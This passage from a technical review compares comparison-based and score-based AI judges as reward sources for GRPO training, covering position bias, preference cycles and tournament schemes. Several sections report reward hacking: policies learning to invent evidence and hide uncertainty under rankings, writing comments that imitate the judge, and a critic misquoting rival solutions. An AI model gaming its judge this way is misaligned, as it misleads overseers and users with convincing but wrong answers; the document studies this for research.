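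A judge that scores one answer at a time still has to choose from a list if the prompt defines each score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested six open-weight judges on rubrics with scores from 1 to 5, using ten orders of the options so that each score appeared in each position twice. A judge without position bias would pick the option in each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was almost even.

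If the score options are always listed from 1 to 5, a bias towards the last option looks like leniency. Subtracting the group average removes the part of the bias that is the same for all answers. But the bias probably affects the score more when the judge hesitates between two options, so part of it would differ between answers and remain after the subtraction.

The order of criteria also affects scores. In prompts with several criteria to score, moving one up or down the list changed its average score by as much as 0.80 points on the five-point scale.

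These effects can change which answer wins. On 15% to 41% of prompts, using a single fixed option order led to a different best answer out of four than averaging over ten orders. Some of these changes may reflect how ties were broken rather than position bias, because the judges ran at temperature 0, where a fixed order gives nearly the same whole-number score every time.

In GRPO, a developer who shuffles the options should use the same orders for every answer in a group. If each answer had its own random order, position bias that was mostly shared across the group would become a random difference between answers.

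### What the remedies cost

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair twice, once in each order. For a group of eight answers, this raises the number of calls from 28 to 56. Lukassen and colleagues did this with typed decision models and averaged the two probabilities. Accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, so removing the bias did not always improve the verdicts much.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting a verdict if it is the same in both orders and recording a tie otherwise. In the example with $\Delta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, the better answer wins both times in 26% of pairs, the worse one wins both times in 3%, and 71% are ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the better answer's average is 61% again, so this method gives the same rewards as averaging the two verdicts. If disagreements are discarded instead, the better answer wins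 88% of the remaining pairs regardless of $\beta$, but most pairs produce no signal even though each requires two judge calls.

For batch ranking, the equivalent of a swap is to rotate the list until each answer has appeared in every position. With eight answers, this takes 8 calls instead of 1, and the judge reads 64 answers in total, compared with 112 for all pairs in both orders. Fewer orders may be enough. For rubric options, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that ten different orders improved agreement with people, and that three orders gave 70% of that improvement and five gave 87%. Repeating the same order ten times gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

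Telling the judge to ignore the order is easy but unreliable. Lukassen and colleagues included this instruction in every prompt, and all eight typed decision models were still biased. A similar instruction about rubric options reduced the bias by only about 1%.

Letting the judge reason first helps more. With the Qwen3 judge described earlier, Jayarao and colleagues found that reasoning raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a swap from 83.4% to 91.3%. It also made the judge more accurate on all four kinds of task. Reasoning took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation, about the same as adding a second call.

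### Training the judge to treat both orders alike

Developers can also train the judge to avoid this bias. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes a training stage that teaches a judge to prefer verdicts unaffected by order, length or formatting. Leaving this stage out lowered agreement with human labels from 76.8% to 75.7%, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the drop is due to order.

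Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, target order directly. Their algorithm, equivalent initial state GRPO (EIS-GRPO), trains the judge on pairs in which one answer is known to be correct. For each pair, the judge writes 32 verdicts, 16 in each order, and earns a reward for naming the correct answer, plus a smaller one for proper formatting. The advantage of a verdict with reward $R$ is the sum of two terms:

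$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}_{\text{both orders}}}{\text{std}_{\text{both orders}}} + \frac{R - \text{mean}_{\text{same order}}}{\text{std}_{\text{same order}}}$$

Suppose a judge that favours the first answer is right 12 times out of 16 when the correct answer comes first and 4 times out of 16 when it comes second. Without the formatting reward, the advantages are as follows.

| Correct answer | Verdict | Number | Both-orders term | Same-order term | Sum |
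|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Right | 12 | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| First | Wrong | 4 | −1.00 | −1.73 | −2.73 |
| Second | Right | 4 | +1.00 | +1.73 | +2.73 |
| Second | Wrong | 12 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

Xu, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on about 10,000 pairs of answers to mathematics and logical reading questions. They tested it on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs. In the last column of the next table, a pair counts as half right if the verdict changed with the order of the answers.

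| Training | Right in both orders | Same verdict in both orders | Accuracy with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 68.9% | 64.7% |
| GRPO, one order per pair | 52.0% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| GRPO, both orders as separate examples, double training time | 51.7% | 77.7% | 62.9% |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9% | 81.1% | 66.3% |

EIS-GRPO made the judge much more consistent across the two orders, but some of the added consistency was in wrong verdicts. The judge got 199 pairs right in both orders, up from 172, and 85 wrong in both, up from 69. With half credit for inconsistent verdicts, accuracy improved by only 1.6 points. A developer who already averages both orders would therefore gain little accuracy from this training. Its main benefit is that a single call becomes more trustworthy, which could remove the need for a second.

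The reason the algorithm works is less clear. Xu, Zhou and colleagues say the both-orders term teaches the judge that the two orders are equivalent. But by the earlier argument about baselines, subtracting a mean over both orders doesn't change the average direction of the update for either order. Training with this term alone left accuracy at 49.1%. Adding the two terms also makes the advantages larger than in ordinary GRPO, and the comparison runs did not control for this.

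The training also lowered the judge's accuracy on two of three tests outside reasoning, from 83.3% to 77.8% on helpfulness and safety and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers to open-ended questions. Its accuracy on summaries rose from 64.2% to 66.9%. A second judge, which started from a weaker general-purpose model, improved on all three. The losses probably come from the narrow training data, but the drop on open-ended answers matters because AI-feedback training depends most on a judge there.

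## What new errors arise when an answer's reward depends on its rivals?

Comparing answers creates errors that absolute scoring can't have. A judge's verdicts can contradict each other, and the ranking of two answers can change when a third answer is replaced. Both errors mostly act like noise. More seriously, some answer nearly always wins even when all of them are wrong, so the policy can learn to make its mistakes sound convincing.

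### Cycles

Pairwise judgments can form a cycle, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Scores can't produce a cycle, because numbers always sort into an order. Suppose A is the best answer and C the worst, so the judge is wrong only about A and C. Each answer wins one of its two comparisons, so all three have a win rate of 0.5 and an advantage of zero. The policy therefore learns nothing from the group, even though two of the three verdicts were right.

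Tripathi and colleagues measured how often an AI judge's preferences were inconsistent on UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with several answers each. They counted a case as inconsistent if the judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C, which may include some ties. This happened in 10.8% of cases with Llama-3-8B as the judge and in 7.6% with the 70B version. A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in 25% of triples.

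Cycles may be more common in GRPO groups, because all the answers come from the same policy and so are likely to be similar in quality. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's judgments generally contradicted each other more when it compared models of similar ability. Having the judge reason first may not help, since *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that reasoning made pairwise judges more accurate but less consistent.

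A single wrong verdict that creates cycles does less damage in a larger group. In the earlier group of eight, the judge ordered the answers A, E, B, D, G, H, C, F. If it wrongly preferred F to A, this would create six three-answer cycles, because A beats each of the six answers in between and each of those beats F. But A's advantage would fall only from +1.53 to +1.29, level with E's, and F's would rise from −1.53 to −1.29.

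Cycles are also a poor measure of how many mistakes a judge makes. If a judge wrongly prefers E to A when the two are adjacent in the correct order, that mistake creates no cycle. A judge that always prefers the longer answer produces no cycles, however often it is wrong.

A policy can't exploit random contradictions in a judge's preferences, but those preferences might form a stable cycle. Suppose the judge prefers concise answers to detailed ones, detailed answers to chatty ones, and chatty answers to concise ones. If the policy writes 60% concise, 20% detailed and 20% chatty answers, a chatty answer beats a random rival 70% of the time, a concise one 50% and a detailed one 30%. Training makes chatty answers more common, which then favours detailed answers, and later concise ones again. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proves that GRPO updates based on comparisons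 need not follow the gradient of any objective, so a policy could keep changing its style without improving. The paper does not test whether real judges cause this.

### Removing contradictory verdicts

In *Taming the Judge*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remove cycles before calculating the rewards. They draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, with no arrow for a tie, and delete the fewest arrows needed to remove every cycle. An answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, which GRPO then normalizes as usual.

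In the group of eight, the method deletes F's win over A. A's advantage becomes +1.42 and E's +1.19, so A leads again. The method works here because the other verdicts show which one doesn't fit. In a cycle of only three answers, deleting any one verdict breaks the cycle, and there are no other verdicts to show which one is wrong. If the method deletes A's win over B, then A, the best answer, ends up last.

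Liu and colleagues measured how often judges contradict themselves, using sets of four answers from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges. On average, 4.9% of the sets contained a cycle, in which the judge preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Qwen3-32B had the highest rate, at 6.7%, whereas coin flips would produce a cycle in 62.5% of sets. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the fewest cycles but poor accuracy, so a consistent judge isn't always accurate.

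They then trained two Qwen3 models on 1,000 user requests, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. They trained the 14B model with GRPO and the 8B model with a related algorithm, GSPO. The table compares their method with other ways of turning the judge's verdicts into rewards.

| Reward | Arena-Hard, 14B | Arena-Hard, 8B | WritingBench, 14B | WritingBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 49.0 | 49.0 | 7.95 | 7.66 |
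| Scores from 1 to 10 | 48.5 | 50.0 | 8.18 | 7.89 |
| Batch ranking | 49.7 | 50.8 | 8.26 | 8.08 |
| Win rates | 51.4 | 51.8 | 8.40 | 8.37 |
| Elo ratings | 51.8 | 51.1 | 8.39 | 8.20 |
| Verdicts without cycles | 52.7 | 52.3 | 8.42 | 8.32 |

Removing cycles raised Arena-Hard scores over plain win rates by 1.3 points for one model and 0.5 for the other. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult requests. On WritingBench, removing cycles scored barely higher for one model and slightly lower for the other. Each figure is the best score from any training step in two runs, which can exaggerate small differences and hides any later decline. The benchmarks also use language-model judges, which may share the training judge's stylistic preferences.

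In a further test on Arena-Hard, deleting the fewest verdicts gave a score of 52.7, compared with 51.6 for breaking cycles at random, 51.2 for leaving them in and 51.0 for reversing verdicts. This suggests which verdicts are deleted matters. But in a group without cycles, the method produces the same advantages as win rates that count a tie as half a win, so any gain should come from the groups with cycles. With the judging prompt from this test, only 6.3% of the benchmark sets had a cycle. Either cycles were much more common during training, or part of the gain is luck.

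Liu and colleagues also report that, among four judging prompts, the more accurate ones led to more cycles. The least accurate prompt instructed the judge to declare a tie when in doubt, and its conflict rate was only 2.3%. A tie adds no arrow and counts as a mistake in the accuracy measure, so the pattern may reflect how often the judge declared ties. Training on win rates from this cautious prompt gave a score of 51.4, against 50.0 to 51.2 for the other three, so allowing ties seems to do little harm in training.

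### When a third answer changes the order

In batch ranking, a judge's ranking of answers A and B can depend on a third answer, C. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 judges rank all three, then replaced C with a different answer. The table shows how often the order of A and B reversed.

| Judge | Third answer listed last | Third answer listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

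A and B kept the same places in the prompt, so a fixed position bias can't explain the reversals. However, the test did not measure how often the order reversed when the judge saw the same three answers twice, so some of the reversals may be random.

In GRPO, all of an answer's rivals change at every step, so the same answer can finish above another in one group and below it in the next. If the rivals' influence is random, it mostly slows learning, as other noise does. But it would act as a steady bias if certain kinds of answers benefited from the rivals they are usually grouped with.

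Studies of human choice describe how two nearly identical options can split the votes between them, which helps a third. This could matter in GRPO, where many answers in a group may be near-copies.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent judges on answers from eight models to 200 prompts. The judges picked the best of three answers, and in some sets two of the three came from closely related models. If three answers are equally good and two near-copies split their votes completely, the third wins half the time and each copy a quarter, so the third answer's odds against either copy double, a shift of 0.69 in log-odds. The measured shift was 0.10, which multiplies the odds by about 1.11. Within individual prompts it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero, though two of the judges showed a clear shift of 0.12.

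*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found an effect of similar size in a model that sorts requests into categories. Adding an option similar to the wrong answer shifted the odds towards the right answer by about 0.10 on the same scale.

Vote-splitting would give an unusual answer a small bonus when the judge picks a single winner. A policy could exploit this only temporarily, because the bonus shrinks as the unusual style becomes common.

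Similarity may affect pairwise comparisons too. In 1.8 million human votes from Chatbot Arena, Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the models' overall scores predicted, which turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. This is possibly because near-copies differ in only a few details, so those details decide the vote. If judges treat two answers from the same policy this way, comparing them would exaggerate small differences, including stylistic ones. The evidence for this is weak. Human comparisons of summaries from the same policy gave a factor of 1.17, but the effect did not hold up in the training part of the data alone.

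### A winner among wrong answers

A strict ranking always puts one answer first, even when all of them are wrong. Suppose a user asks when a town's first public library opened. The right answer is 1887, and the policy writes four wrong ones. A judge that scores them separately gives each 1 out of 10, but if it has to rank them, it has little basis for doing so except their tone.

| Answer | Score | Advantage from scores | Rank | Advantage from ranking |
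|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1923, as the town's records confirm." | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.34 |
| "It opened in 1895." | 1 | 0 | 2 | +0.45 |
| "Probably 1911." | 1 | 0 | 3 | −0.45 |
| "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1902." | 1 | 0 | 4 | −1.34 |

Training on the ranking teaches the policy to invent evidence and stop admitting uncertainty. The policy can easily exploit the ranking this way because sounding confident on a hard question is easier than answering it correctly. The judge could declare a four-way tie if the prompt allows it, but in the earlier tests, judges rarely declared ties when comparing answers.

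Unrounded scores could also favour the confident answer, but a developer could still see from them that all four answers were bad and skip the group. Rankings don't allow this, because four excellent answers get the same set of ranks as four terrible ones.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, so a failure can get a positive advantage even when its reward is negative. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rate pairs of solutions, with rewards from −2 to 1 that favored rating the correct one higher. In one example, the model rated an incorrect program above a correct one and got a reward of −1. The group average was −1.125, so this failure received an advantage of +0.125. In a batch from early in training, 18% of the outputs were failures with a positive advantage.

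The proposed remedy is to subtract the group average or a fixed threshold, whichever is higher, from each answer's reward. With a threshold of 0, the failure in the example gets an advantage of −1. After training on coding problems, the model's average accuracy was 61.7% on mathematics, compared with 60.2% with GRPO, but 65.5% on coding, compared with 67.1%. After training on mathematics, its accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with GRPO on mathematics and about the same on coding.

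Giving a wrong answer a positive advantage is not always harmful. By the earlier argument about baselines, subtracting a fixed threshold instead of the expected reward would not change the average direction of training. Reinforcing the least bad answer can move the model towards a good one if that answer really is less bad. The danger is greatest when wrong answers differ mainly in how convincing they sound.

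This remedy needs rewards with an absolute meaning. Win rates within a group offer no comparable threshold, because a win rate of 0.5 is average for the group whether its answers are good or bad. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) combines ranks with a rule that limits advantages according to correctness, and *Prioritizing the Best* ranks only answers that pass an automatic check. Both need information from outside the ranking, which is hard to get for open-ended tasks.

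A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't automatically provide a floor either, even though it gives scores. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained an image reward model with an objective that rewarded scoring the preferred image higher. The objective kept rewarding wider gaps after the order was right, so scores drifted towards the ends of the scale. Their alternative stops rewarding wider gaps once the gap reaches a set margin.

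### Reward curves that can't rise

Developers usually track training by plotting the average reward. When the reward is an answer's win rate within its group, this curve is flat. For example, comparing every pair of eight answers takes 28 comparisons, each worth one point in total, and each answer takes part in seven. The average win rate is therefore 28/(8 × 7) = 0.5 at every step, whether the policy is improving or getting worse. The average is also constant when answers earn points by their rank in a batch.

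A rising score curve can be misleading too. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge's pass rate for answers to school mathematics problems rose from 65% to 81% in one run, while the share of correct answers stayed near 24%. The pass rate rose similarly in three of five runs. But a developer can compare a rising score with occasional checks of correctness and notice the two diverging. The average win rate within a group, by contrast, stays at 0.5 even as the policy learns to fool the judge.

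Comparing different versions of the policy can show whether it is still changing. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did this for a debate game in which one player solves a mathematics problem and the other criticizes the solution. A single model plays both roles, so a stable win rate could mean that both players are improving or that neither is. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each version of one player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The solver kept improving until about 40% of the way through training, roughly in line with its measured accuracy. There was no clear sign that the players were cycling back to earlier strategies.

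Matches between model versions still depend on the judge. If a later version wins because it writes longer answers, the judge's length bias looks like progress. Comparing every version with the same anchor response also produces a score curve that can rise, but this method has the same weakness.

### Text aimed at the judge or at rivals

In a side experiment in the debate study, Kenton and colleagues trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class without a critic and had a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judge two solutions at a time instead of one. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. This is direct evidence that comparison can speed up reward hacking, though it comes from one kind of task and one pair of models.

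A policy can learn to write text aimed at the judge even without comparison. When the judge saw only one solution, the policy learned to add comments that imitated the judge or another participant. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. These solutions often received high rewards despite being wrong.

False attacks on a rival have appeared in training, but only when the player's role was to attack. In the debate game, the critic's reward was one minus the solver's, so it gained whenever the judge rejected a solution. When the judge was weakened further, the critic often misquoted the solution and made false claims about it. With the standard judge, it mostly pointed out skipped steps or quibbled about the wording of the problem, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. In early experiments without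 a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

In a GRPO group, the policy generates each answer without access to the others, so no answer can criticize a particular rival. An answer could still include a claim that other answers are likely to be wrong. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* shows why training might favor such a claim. If an answer can affect its rivals' rewards, GRPO reinforces it for lowering them, even if its own reward stays the same.

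Suppose a judge reads four equally good answers together and would give each a 6. If a remark in the first answer makes the judge lower the other three to 5, the first answer's advantage rises from 0 to +1.73 and the others' fall to −0.58. With absolute scoring, the remark can't affect the other answers' scores. It is still a conjecture that policies learn to write such remarks in group comparisons.

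## Do models trained on comparisons turn out better than models trained on scores?

In most experiments from 2026, models trained on comparisons did better than models trained on separate scores, by about 2 to 25 points on scales of 0 to 100. However, most of these experiments also changed something besides the format of the judgment, and few show whether comparing makes training more robust to a biased judge.

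Two of the main experiments trained agents, which are models that work in many steps and use tools such as web search. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to plan trips and write research reports, with the stronger Qwen3-Max as the judge. They also trained it on open-ended writing. For Tournament-GRPO, Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write research reports, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge.

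Two other studies used general chatbot requests. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with judges they had built from about 40,500 human preferences. *RankBuffer* (2026) compares eleven kinds of reward using the same policy (Qwen3-8B), 1,000 requests and judge (Qwen3-30B-A3B).

In the last two studies, the judge read a whole group of answers at once. Yang and colleagues built a judge called GRRM that reads all the candidate translations of a text. Jia and colleagues trained a model to reason about images, and their judge ranked only the answers that had passed an automatic check.

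| Experiment | Task and measure | Best run trained on scores | Best run trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Trip planning, win rate against stored answers | 17.2 | 41.8 |
| Yang and colleagues, tournaments | Research reports, after one pass through the data | 42.79 | 52.28 |
| Wang and colleagues | General requests, AlpacaEval 2 | 33.2 | 41.3 |
| *RankBuffer* | General requests, AlpacaEval 2 | 74.22 | 82.92 |
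| Yang and colleagues, translation | English into seven languages, judge's score | 82.00 | 83.86 |
| Jia and colleagues | Image questions, correct answers with consistent reasoning | 52.3 | 54.7 |

The two AlpacaEval results are not comparable because different models did the evaluating. The 82.92 comes from counting wins over all pairs, and the paper's own method, also called RankBuffer, reached 82.80. The 82.00 in translation comes from BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares each translation with a human reference translation, and most open-ended tasks have no such reference.

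### Why separate scores might teach less

As a policy improves, its answers to a prompt become more alike, and a judge that scores them one at a time may put them all between 0.8 and 0.9. Zhang and colleagues argue that random noise in the judge's scores then hides the differences in quality. They had the judge repeatedly score every answer in a group for one example prompt. A single answer's score varied between repeats about as much as the scores of different answers varied within one round.

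This is a serious problem because the spread of scores within one round includes the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation four-fifths as large as that spread, it accounts for 64% of the variance in the scores. Quality then accounts for at most 36%, so the scores correlate with quality at no more than 0.6. If the noise were as large as the whole spread, the scores would contain no information about quality.

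Zhang and colleagues count a preference for length as part of the noise. But a judge that favors long answers does so on every call, so scoring the same answer repeatedly would not reveal the preference. It would look like a real difference between answers. The measurement therefore supports using comparisons to reduce noise, but gives little evidence about their effect on bias.

Judges that reason before giving a verdict also usually assign it a probability close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning has already determined the verdict. Wang and colleagues trained a judge to rate single answers and found that about 88% of the probabilities for its final rating were below 0.1 or above 0.9. A policy trained with these probabilities as rewards would often get almost the same reward for two good answers of different quality.

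In the translation study, Yang and colleagues measured how much a judge gains from seeing the candidates together by calculating the share of pairs it put in the correct order. Across six sets of translations, Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 56.2% when it scored translations separately and 70.1% when it read each group together. On a set of difficult Chinese and English texts with idioms and slang, its accuracy rose from 51.3% to 88.9%. A tie counts as a mistake if one translation is better, so part of this gain comes from breaking ties between translations that had both received top scores.

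### Turning matches into rewards

Tournament-GRPO compares eight answers in a knockout tournament, which takes seven comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. The algorithm shuffles the answers and pairs them off, and the judge picks a winner in each pair. The four winners meet in a second round, and the two remaining answers meet in a final. An answer earns one point for each win.

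A single tournament ranks the answers only roughly, because half of them get the same lowest reward. The eight answers end with 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points, which GRPO turns into advantages of +2.02 for the first, +1.07 for the second, +0.12 for the next two and −0.83 for the other four. The draw also matters. In one tournament out of seven, the second-best answer meets the best one in the first round and gets no points. Repeating the tournament with new draws reduces this luck, and three tournaments take only 21 comparisons.

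ArenaRL instead uses a provisional ranking to set the knockout pairings. The policy first writes one answer by always choosing the most probable next token, and the judge compares the other seven answers with it to produce the ranking. The knockout then pairs the highest-ranked answer with the lowest-ranked, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on, so the best answers should not meet early. When two answers lose in the same round, the one with the higher average score in its matches so far ranks higher.

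To counter position bias, the judge in ArenaRL evaluates each pair it compares in both orders. It scores both answers each time, and the answer with the higher total wins. A group of eight answers needs 28 calls, compared with 56 if every possible pair were evaluated in both orders.

Zhang and colleagues tested five ways of organizing the matches on trip planning, with eight answers per group. Before this training, the policy's win rate was 16.4%.

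| Format | Matches per group | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer against one reference answer | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (answers with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Single elimination, arranged draw | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The arranged draw used half as many matches as comparing all pairs and came close to the same result. The test had only 250 requests, though, so a gap of two points is about five requests, and the order of the formats in the middle of the table is uncertain.

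RankBuffer reuses old judgments. For each request, it stores four answers in order from worst to best. One call to the judge places a new answer on this scale, for example between the second and third stored answers. If several new answers land in the same interval, another call ranks them against each other. The eight answers then receive evenly spaced rewards from −1 to +1. During training, new answers extend the scale at either end or fill a crowded interval, and stored answers drop out if no new ones land next to them for three passes through the data.

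The judge needs to see the text of the stored answers. When *RankBuffer* showed it only their labels, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 82.80 to 51.93, far below the 72.73 that GRPO reached with ordinary scores from 0 to 10. With labels alone, the judge has to grade each answer on a five-step scale whose steps have no meaning, and the later ranking within each interval can't correct an answer that was put in the wrong interval.

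### Where scores did as well

The results for research reports changed a lot between the first and second pass through the data. GDPO in the table is a score-based method that normalizes each criterion's scores separately. The last row averages ten tournament designs, which differ in the number of repeats and in whether each match compares two or four answers.

| Reward | After one pass | After two passes |
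|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 32.13 | 32.13 |
| One overall score | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| One score per criterion | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| All pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Four knockout tournaments | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| Average of ten tournament designs | 47.1 | 51.8 |

After two passes, GDPO had caught up with all-pairs comparison, while training on one overall score had lost all its gains from the first pass. How an algorithm uses scores can therefore matter as much as whether it uses scores or comparisons.

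The lead of tournaments over all pairs, 52.28 to 46.25, also partly reflects picking the best of ten tournament designs. On average, the ten led by only about one point. More repeats should make the ranking more reliable, but three tournaments did better than four in the first pass and much worse in the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that some designs suit early training and others late training, but it could also be luck, because each figure comes from a single training run. The lead over scores is better supported, since the five score-based runs averaged 39.0 after the first pass and 39.8 after the second.

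GDPO's success did not carry over to general requests. *RankBuffer* reports the average of four benchmarks for each reward and the number of calls to the judge during training.

| Reward | Average score | Judge calls (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 35.0 | – |
| GDPO | 48.63 | 144 |
| GRPO with scores | 53.06 | 31 |
| DAPO with scores | 53.44 | 31 |
| Wins against seven fixed answers | 51.61 | 219 |
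| All pairs, converted to ranks | 56.38 | 103 |
| Tournament-GRPO | 56.82 | 84 |
| RankBuffer | 57.27 | 37 |
| ArenaRL | 57.47 | 101 |
| All pairs, counting wins | 57.71 | 104 |

The two versions of all-pairs comparison should give almost the same advantages when the judge's verdicts form a consistent order, yet they ended 1.3 points apart. Differences of this size between methods may therefore be due to chance. The gap between ordinary scores and the five best comparison methods is larger, at about 3 to 4 points.

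One comparison method did worse than ordinary scores. It rewarded each answer for the number of wins against seven fixed answers from other models. The policy probably improved beyond those answers. Once every answer in a group beats all seven, the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that group, as in the earlier example with an anchor response. RankBuffer's data is consistent with this explanation, since by the end of training, 82% of the top tenth of its stored answers were new answers that had beaten the whole scale.

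In RRC, Wang and colleagues did slightly better by comparing each new answer with eight stored answers from a reference policy than by comparing the new answers with each other. The stored answers may have stayed competitive for longer there, or the weaker result with fixed answers in the other experiment may have depended on the particular set it used.

### Did comparing make the difference?

The largest lead, in ArenaRL, is also the hardest to interpret, because the two judges did not see the same material. The comparing judge read the policy's reasoning, tool use and final answer, while the scoring judge read only the final answer. A judge that sees a wasted search or faulty reasoning can reward better planning without comparing answers. The main ArenaRL run for trip planning also used groups of 16. With groups of eight, its win rate was 32.5% instead of 41.8%, still well above the 16.4%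 for GRPO with scores.

On research reports, ArenaRL had a win rate of 64.3%, compared with 25.2% for GRPO with scores. These rates include only finished reports, and many attempts ran out of space before reaching an answer. The ArenaRL policy finished 99 of 100 reports and the GRPO policy finished 17, down from 32 before this training, so the two win rates cover different sets of questions. On open-ended writing, where tool use matters less, the gap was smaller, with ArenaRL at 80.30 and GRPO at 73.60.

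In RRC, the baseline for the often-quoted rise from 35.8 to 41.3 on AlpacaEval 2 already used comparison. Its reward was the probability that an answer would beat one reference answer from the policy, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of switching from scoring to comparing. The table shows the steps for the 8-billion-parameter judges. MATH-500 and MMLU-Redux test mathematics and general knowledge, using questions with known answers.

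| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | 55.4 |
| Score from a reward model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 52.7 |
| Probability of beating one reference answer | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 51.4 |
| Wins against the rest of the group | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 55.1 |
| Wins against eight stored answers | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 55.4 |
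| The same, with eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 56.9 |

The best run beat the score-based run by 8.1 points on AlpacaEval 2. The result rose by 2.6 points with the move to one opponent, 3.6 with the move to eight and 1.9 with voting. The move to one opponent also changed the judge. The comparing judge wrote out its reasoning and was trained on written explanations of human preferences, while the scoring judge was trained only on which answer people preferred.

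More opponents also mean more calls to the judge, so Wang and colleagues compared the methods with an equal number of calls, using 3-billion-parameter judges. Using all the calls on a single opponent gave 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with majority votes and 30.1 with averaged probabilities. Counting wins against the rest of the group gave 36.4, and counting wins against stored answers gave 35.8. This makes sense, because eight opponents of different quality place an answer on a nine-level scale, whereas eight votes against one opponent show only whether the answer is better than that opponent.

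In the experiment on image questions, the two rewards also treat wrong answers differently. Jia and colleagues' ranking reward redistributes credit among correct answers and gives wrong ones nothing, while their scoring reward gives every answer, including wrong ones, a bonus of up to one point for its reasoning. Part of ranking's 2.4-point lead may therefore come from not rewarding well-argued wrong answers. The lead also depends heavily on WeMath, one of the five benchmarks, where ranking led by 7 points, compared with an average of 1.3 on the other four.

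Tournament-GRPO and RankBuffer give the fairest tests because they use the same policy, data and judge for every method. But even in these tests, switching to comparisons both changed what the judge saw and replaced uneven scores with wins or evenly spaced ranks. The image-generation study described earlier separated these two changes by converting ordinary scores into win rates, and that conversion accounted for about an eighth of the gain. Neither Tournament-GRPO nor RankBuffer includes a similar run.

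### Would the same budget improve scoring?

Comparisons require the judge to process more text, and extra judging might improve scores too. In the RankBuffer experiments, the judge processed 25 million tokens for GRPO with scores, 89 million for RankBuffer, about 155 million for ArenaRL, and 188 million for all pairs converted to ranks, which is about seven and a half times as many as for scores.

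The methods can differ more in training time than in number of calls. For research reports, Yang and colleagues measured training times of 11.5 hours with scores, 88.6 hours with all pairs and 67.8 hours with three tournaments. A single tournament took 59.7 hours, even though it used seven calls per group and basic scoring used eight. Each comparison requires reading two long reports, and a knockout round can't start until the previous one has finished.

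The difference was smaller in RRC, where training took 8.2 hours with a scoring reward model, 10.6 with stored answers and 13.2 with comparisons within the group. A judge that ranks the whole group, like GRRM or the one for image questions, needs only one call per group.

If noise is the main weakness of scores, a developer could spend the extra budget on scoring each answer several times and averaging the results. In the earlier example, where noise makes up 64% of the variance, one score correlates with quality at 0.6, and the average of seven independent scores would correlate at about 0.89. The judge would have to sample its scores with some randomness, because a judge that always picks the most probable score would mostly repeat the same one.

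The score-based runs in Tournament-GRPO and RankBuffer did not average repeated scores. GDPO used 144,000 calls in the RankBuffer experiments, but it used them to score separate criteria. The equal-budget test in RRC also used the extra calls for comparisons with one opponent. These experiments therefore show that comparisons beat single scores, but not that they would beat averaged scores with the same number of calls.

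### Do the gains show robustness to bias?

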